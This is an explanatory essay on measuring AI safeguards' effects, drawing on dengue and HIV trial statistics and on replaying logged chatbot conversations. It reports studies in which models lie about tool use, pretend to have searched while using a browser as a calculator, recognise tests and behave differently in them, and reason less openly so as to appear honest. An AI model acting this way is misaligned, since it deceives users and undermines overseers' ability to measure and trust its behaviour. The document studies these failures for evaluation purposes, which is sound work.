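When the Yogyakarta researchers planned their trial, nobody had published a sample-size formula for this design, according to the protocol, *The AWED trial*, so they used simulation. They took past counts of dengue and other fevers in the 24 clusters, reduced the dengue counts in half of the clusters, and recorded how often the analysis found the effect. With 1,000 dengue cases, it detected a 50% reduction in 89% of the balanced assignments but a 40% reduction in only 61%. A later simulation, which also let the number of patients in each cluster vary by chance, showed that 400 cases would be enough. This was fortunate, because dengue was unusually rare in the trial's first year and the researchers had to extend enrolment by 12 months.

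If patients were independent of each other, far fewer would do. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an odds ratio is

variance of the log odds ratio = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

where a and b are the numbers of test-positives in the two arms, and c and d are the numbers of test-negatives. The standard error is the square root of this variance. For 80% power, the true log odds ratio has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The log of 0.5 is −0.69, so the standard error must be no more than about 0.25. An intervention that halves the disease splits the cases one to two, and 25 cases in one arm and 50 in the other give a standard error of 0.24 if test-negatives are so plentiful that their terms are negligible. About 75 cases are therefore enough. With four test-negatives for every case the number rises to about 90, and with only one it rises to about 140.

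A Colombian study shows the risk of planning with this formula. *Reduced dengue incidence following city-wide wMel Wolbachia mosquito releases* describes a test-negative comparison of three treated and three untreated areas. Without allowing for clustering, the researchers first calculated that they needed 88 dengue cases, with four controls each. They later reduced the target to 63 cases, partly because the Yogyakarta result led them to expect a larger effect. After screening 25,304 patients with fever, they had 23 cases. The odds ratio was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.17, which is consistent with either a large benefit or none. More cases would have helped only up to a point. Even if the researchers had chosen the treated areas at random, six areas are too few for a re-randomisation test to give a p-value below 0.05.

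Clustering made the Yogyakarta estimate much less precise. Putting the trial's four totals into the formula gives a standard error of 0.14 for the log odds ratio, but Wang and colleagues analysed the same odds ratio by cluster and got 0.29. The variance is the square of the standard error, so it was about 4.5 times as large, and the trial's 385 cases gave only about as much information as 86 independent ones.

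Most of the extra variance came from differences between clusters, which more patients per cluster cannot remove. Quadrupling the number of patients in the same clusters would have lowered the standard error only from 0.29 to about 0.26. Doubling the number of clusters, with as many patients in each as before, would have lowered it to about 0.21.

A better analysis can recover some of the loss. Wang and colleagues' log-contrast had a standard error of 0.21, or 0.16 after adjusting for each cluster's population and share of children. All of these figures are uncertain because they come from 24 clusters, and they may be slightly too high because the calculation ignored the constraints on the random assignment. Utarini and colleagues' published confidence interval for the trial implies a standard error of about 0.22, which would make the variance 2.5 times what the simple formula gives.

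### From five months to four centuries

An AI company that randomises accounts can have millions of units instead of 24. Suppose a chatbot has 2 million accounts in each arm, and without the safeguard the target harm occurs on one account in 10,000 each month. The control arm then has 200 harms a month and, if the safeguard halves the risk, the treated arm has 100. If users report 5% of them, the company receives 10 reports a month from the control arm and 5 from the treated arm, so it reaches 75 reports in five months.

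The time rises in proportion as the harm becomes rarer.

| Accounts harmed each month without the safeguard | Reports a month, both arms | Time to 75 reports | Time if users reported every harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 5 months | 1 week |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 4 years | 2.5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.15 | 42 years | 2 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.015 | about 400 years | 21 years |

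Better reporting would make trials of moderately rare harms practical, but a trial would still be impractical in the last row, where the two arms together have fewer than four harms a year.

Even the first row is optimistic, because it assumes plenty of test-negatives and independent accounts. If the company had to randomise customer organisations and needed 400 reports, as in the dengue trials, it would wait more than two years. A less effective safeguard would also take longer to evaluate. Detecting a 20% reduction takes about 640 reports, or three years at this rate.

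A five-month trial would probably also run into at least one update to the model, with the same complications as in a staggered rollout.

### Searching every conversation

The company could instead run a classifier over its usage logs and count harms directly. It would not need test-negatives, because it knows how many accounts are in each arm and the count does not depend on anyone choosing to report. In the example, it could count up to 300 harms a month instead of 15.

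Because almost all accounts are harmless, even a low false-positive rate can hide a safeguard's effect. If the classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts, it adds about 2,000 false cases to each arm. The control arm then has 2,200 flagged accounts and the treated arm 2,100. The ratio of treated to control is 0.95, so a safeguard that halves the harm appears to prevent only 5% of it.

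As with a faulty laboratory test, subtracting the false cases works only if the company knows the error rate almost exactly. If it assumed 0.105% instead of 0.1%, it would conclude that the safeguard had eliminated the harm.

The difference between the arms is more robust than the ratio, because the treated arm has 100 fewer flagged accounts as long as both arms have the same error rate. But a small difference in error rates is enough to hide the effect. If the safeguard's warnings made harmless conversations look slightly more suspicious, and the treated arm's error rate rose to 0.105%, both arms would have 2,200 flagged accounts.

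User reports avoid most of this problem because users have already done some of the sorting. Suppose each arm also produces 400 other complaints a month. The target harm then makes up 10 of the control arm's 410 complaints, or one in 41, compared with one in 10,000 accounts. A classifier with the same 0.1% error rate would add less than one false case a month. In practice its error rate would probably be higher, because complaints about harmless mistakes are harder to tell apart from complaints about dangerous ones than ordinary conversations are.

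Reviewing the flagged accounts a second time can similarly raise the share of true cases. The table compares these options, assuming each keeps all the true cases.

| What the company counts | Control arm, per month | Treated arm, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, one classifier | 2,200 | 2,100 | 0.95 |
| The same, then a second classifier that removes 80% of the false cases | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
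| The same, then human reviewers who remove 99% of them | 220 | 120 | 0.55 |
| Reports, with 1% of other complaints misclassified | 14 | 9 | 0.64 |
| Reports, with 0.1% of other complaints misclassified | 10.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |

With human review, the logs would provide enough data to detect this effect in just over a week. Reviewers would read 4,300 accounts a month, or they could read a random tenth of them and still find more true cases than the reports contain. A second classifier is cheaper, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two language models may both misclassify a crime novelist's questions as a real plan.

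Classifiers and reviewers may still treat the two arms differently, so they need the same masking as the investigators of complaints.

### Replaying real conversations

AI companies already use their logs to measure how often models misbehave. OpenAI used its records of ChatGPT use for its estimates of suicidal conversations and its test for sycophancy in GPT-5, both described earlier. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used old ChatGPT conversations to predict, before a new OpenAI model was released, how often it would fail.

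The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades that reply for 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the failure rate with the forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations with successive versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026.

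One reason to use real conversations is that ordinary safety tests contain difficult prompts, so they reveal little about how often failures happen in normal use. OpenAI's summary of the method adds that models have become better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations.

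In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven.

The predicted rates were less reliable. The table shows three good forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the three worst, as failures per 100,000 replies.

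| Type of failure | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

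Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live service, including in how the tools behaved. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

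Overall, replay did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in eight of those 11 categories. Companies most need to know about these categories, but they can't tell in advance which ones they are. The forecasts were also not made entirely before release, because the researchers improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at its real failure rates.

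They also found that, in the typical category, the failure rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) may explain part of this. A fall in logged harm after a safeguard's launch could therefore be ordinary variation, so a randomised control arm is still needed even with good logs.

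Replay could also be adapted to test a safeguard. The company would generate two replies to each conversation, one with the safeguard and one without, and show users neither. If the safeguard halved a failure rate of 30 per 100,000, about 170,000 conversations, a small fraction of a large chatbot's traffic, would produce 75 failures across the two sets of replies. Flaws in the replay system would affect both sets and might partly cancel. But the comparison would stop after one reply, so it would not show whether a user who got a refusal rephrased the request, opened a second account or went to a competitor.

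Samples of conversations can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. Even in their largest sample, about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to notice a new kind of failure only if it occurred at least about three times per 100,000 conversations. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this in the estimate, but that would work only if researchers already knew roughly which conversations those were.

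Outsiders usually cannot do any of this because they don't have the logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers using public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a collection of such conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator could use them to spot large differences between models, but could hardly use them to measure the effect of one safeguard.

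### Harms that logs do not show

A log contains what the user typed and what the system did, so it misses the many harms that happen later and elsewhere. A chatbot may recommend a dose that is safe for most people but dangerous for a user with kidney disease who did not mention it. The conversation looks harmless, and only the user, a relative or a doctor can report what followed. Similarly, a polite request for payment can have the same text whether it is honest or part of a fraud.

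Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. People with something to hide may well prefer the settings and services the study excluded, so failure rates in the remaining conversations could be a poor guide to misuse. A company's logs also don't cover models that people download and run on their own computers.

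Harms that develop slowly are also hard to detect because each reply in a months-long conversation may be acceptable by itself while the user becomes more isolated or deluded. Williams and colleagues' graders labelled only the last reply. A classifier that read a user's whole history could do better, but someone would first have to decide when dependence becomes harmful, and the user's family may judge that better than anyone reading the transcript.

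The graders can also miss deception. They judged it partly from the model's written reasoning, which works only if that reasoning reveals what the model intended. A model that reasoned less openly could appear to have become more honest.

A company can use the logs to check the reports for harms that appear in both. After five months of the example trial, careful review of the logs would have found about 1,000 harmed accounts in the control arm and 500 in the treated arm, and users would have reported 50 and 25 of them. The reporting rate is 5% in both arms, which suggests that the safeguard has not changed it, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so a fairly large change is still possible. A company that has reviewed its logs this carefully doesn't need the reports to measure these harms. The check is useful for similar harms that the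 logs miss, although their reporting rate may differ because people may report an injury more readily than a bad answer.

### Using other harms to make the estimate more precise

When the number of people at risk is known, as it is in usage logs, researchers don't need control outcomes to stand in for it and can use them to reduce chance error instead. Ashby, Zhang and colleagues show how this works in a trial of an antibody against HIV in *Improving the efficiency of infectious disease prevention trials* (2026).

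Whether someone catches HIV depends heavily on how often they are exposed to it, which researchers can hardly measure at the start of a trial. They can use other sexually transmitted infections caught during the trial as a sign of exposure. The antibody cannot prevent gonorrhoea, so a participant in either arm who catches it has probably been more exposed to HIV than average. If one arm happens to include more of these people, the analysis can adjust for the difference.

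The trial randomised 2,701 men who have sex with men and transgender women to a high dose, a low dose or a placebo, and tested them for HIV every four weeks. Adjusting for a risk score from the start of the trial reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 2.5%. Adjusting for the time until a participant's first rectal gonorrhoea infection reduced it by 26.9%, and the same adjustment for syphilis reduced it by 26.5%. A 27% reduction improves precision as much as enrolling 37% more people. With such an adjustment, the estimated efficacy went from 27% (−12% to 52%) to 22% (−12% to 46%), so the antibody may still have had no effect.

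Other trials may gain less. In Ashby and colleagues' simulations, the variance fell by about 8% when the correlation between the two infection times was 0.5, and by about 31% when it was 0.8. A gain of 27% therefore suggests a strong link, but placebo recipients who caught gonorrhoea had only about a 50% higher risk of HIV than those who didn't, so the estimated gain may be partly luck. The simulations also showed that adjusting for an unrelated infection does almost no harm.

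The method depends on the same assumption as a test-negative trial, that the intervention has no effect on the control outcome. The researchers could check this here, and gonorrhoea was about equally common with the antibody and the placebo. People who leave the trial early have less time to catch gonorrhoea, so if the treatment affected who left, simply separating participants with and without a recorded infection would bias the result. Ashby and colleagues' method corrects for this by estimating how likely each person was to remain under observation.

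In a trial of a filter against requests for malware, the control outcome could be another misuse that the filter doesn't target, such as writing fake product reviews. Users who ask for one may be more likely to ask for the other. If adjusting for the control outcome reduced the number of cases needed by as much as it did in the HIV trial, the company would need about 55 cases instead of 75. But a user who is refused help with malware may close the account, which would also stop the fake reviews. The filter would then have affected the control outcome, and adjusting for it could bias the estimate.

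Records from before the trial don't have this problem, since the filter can't have changed them. They may also be more useful to an AI company than the baseline risk score was to the HIV researchers, because the company may have months of logs showing what each account's user had already tried to do. But new accounts have no such history, and people just banned for misuse are likely to open them.
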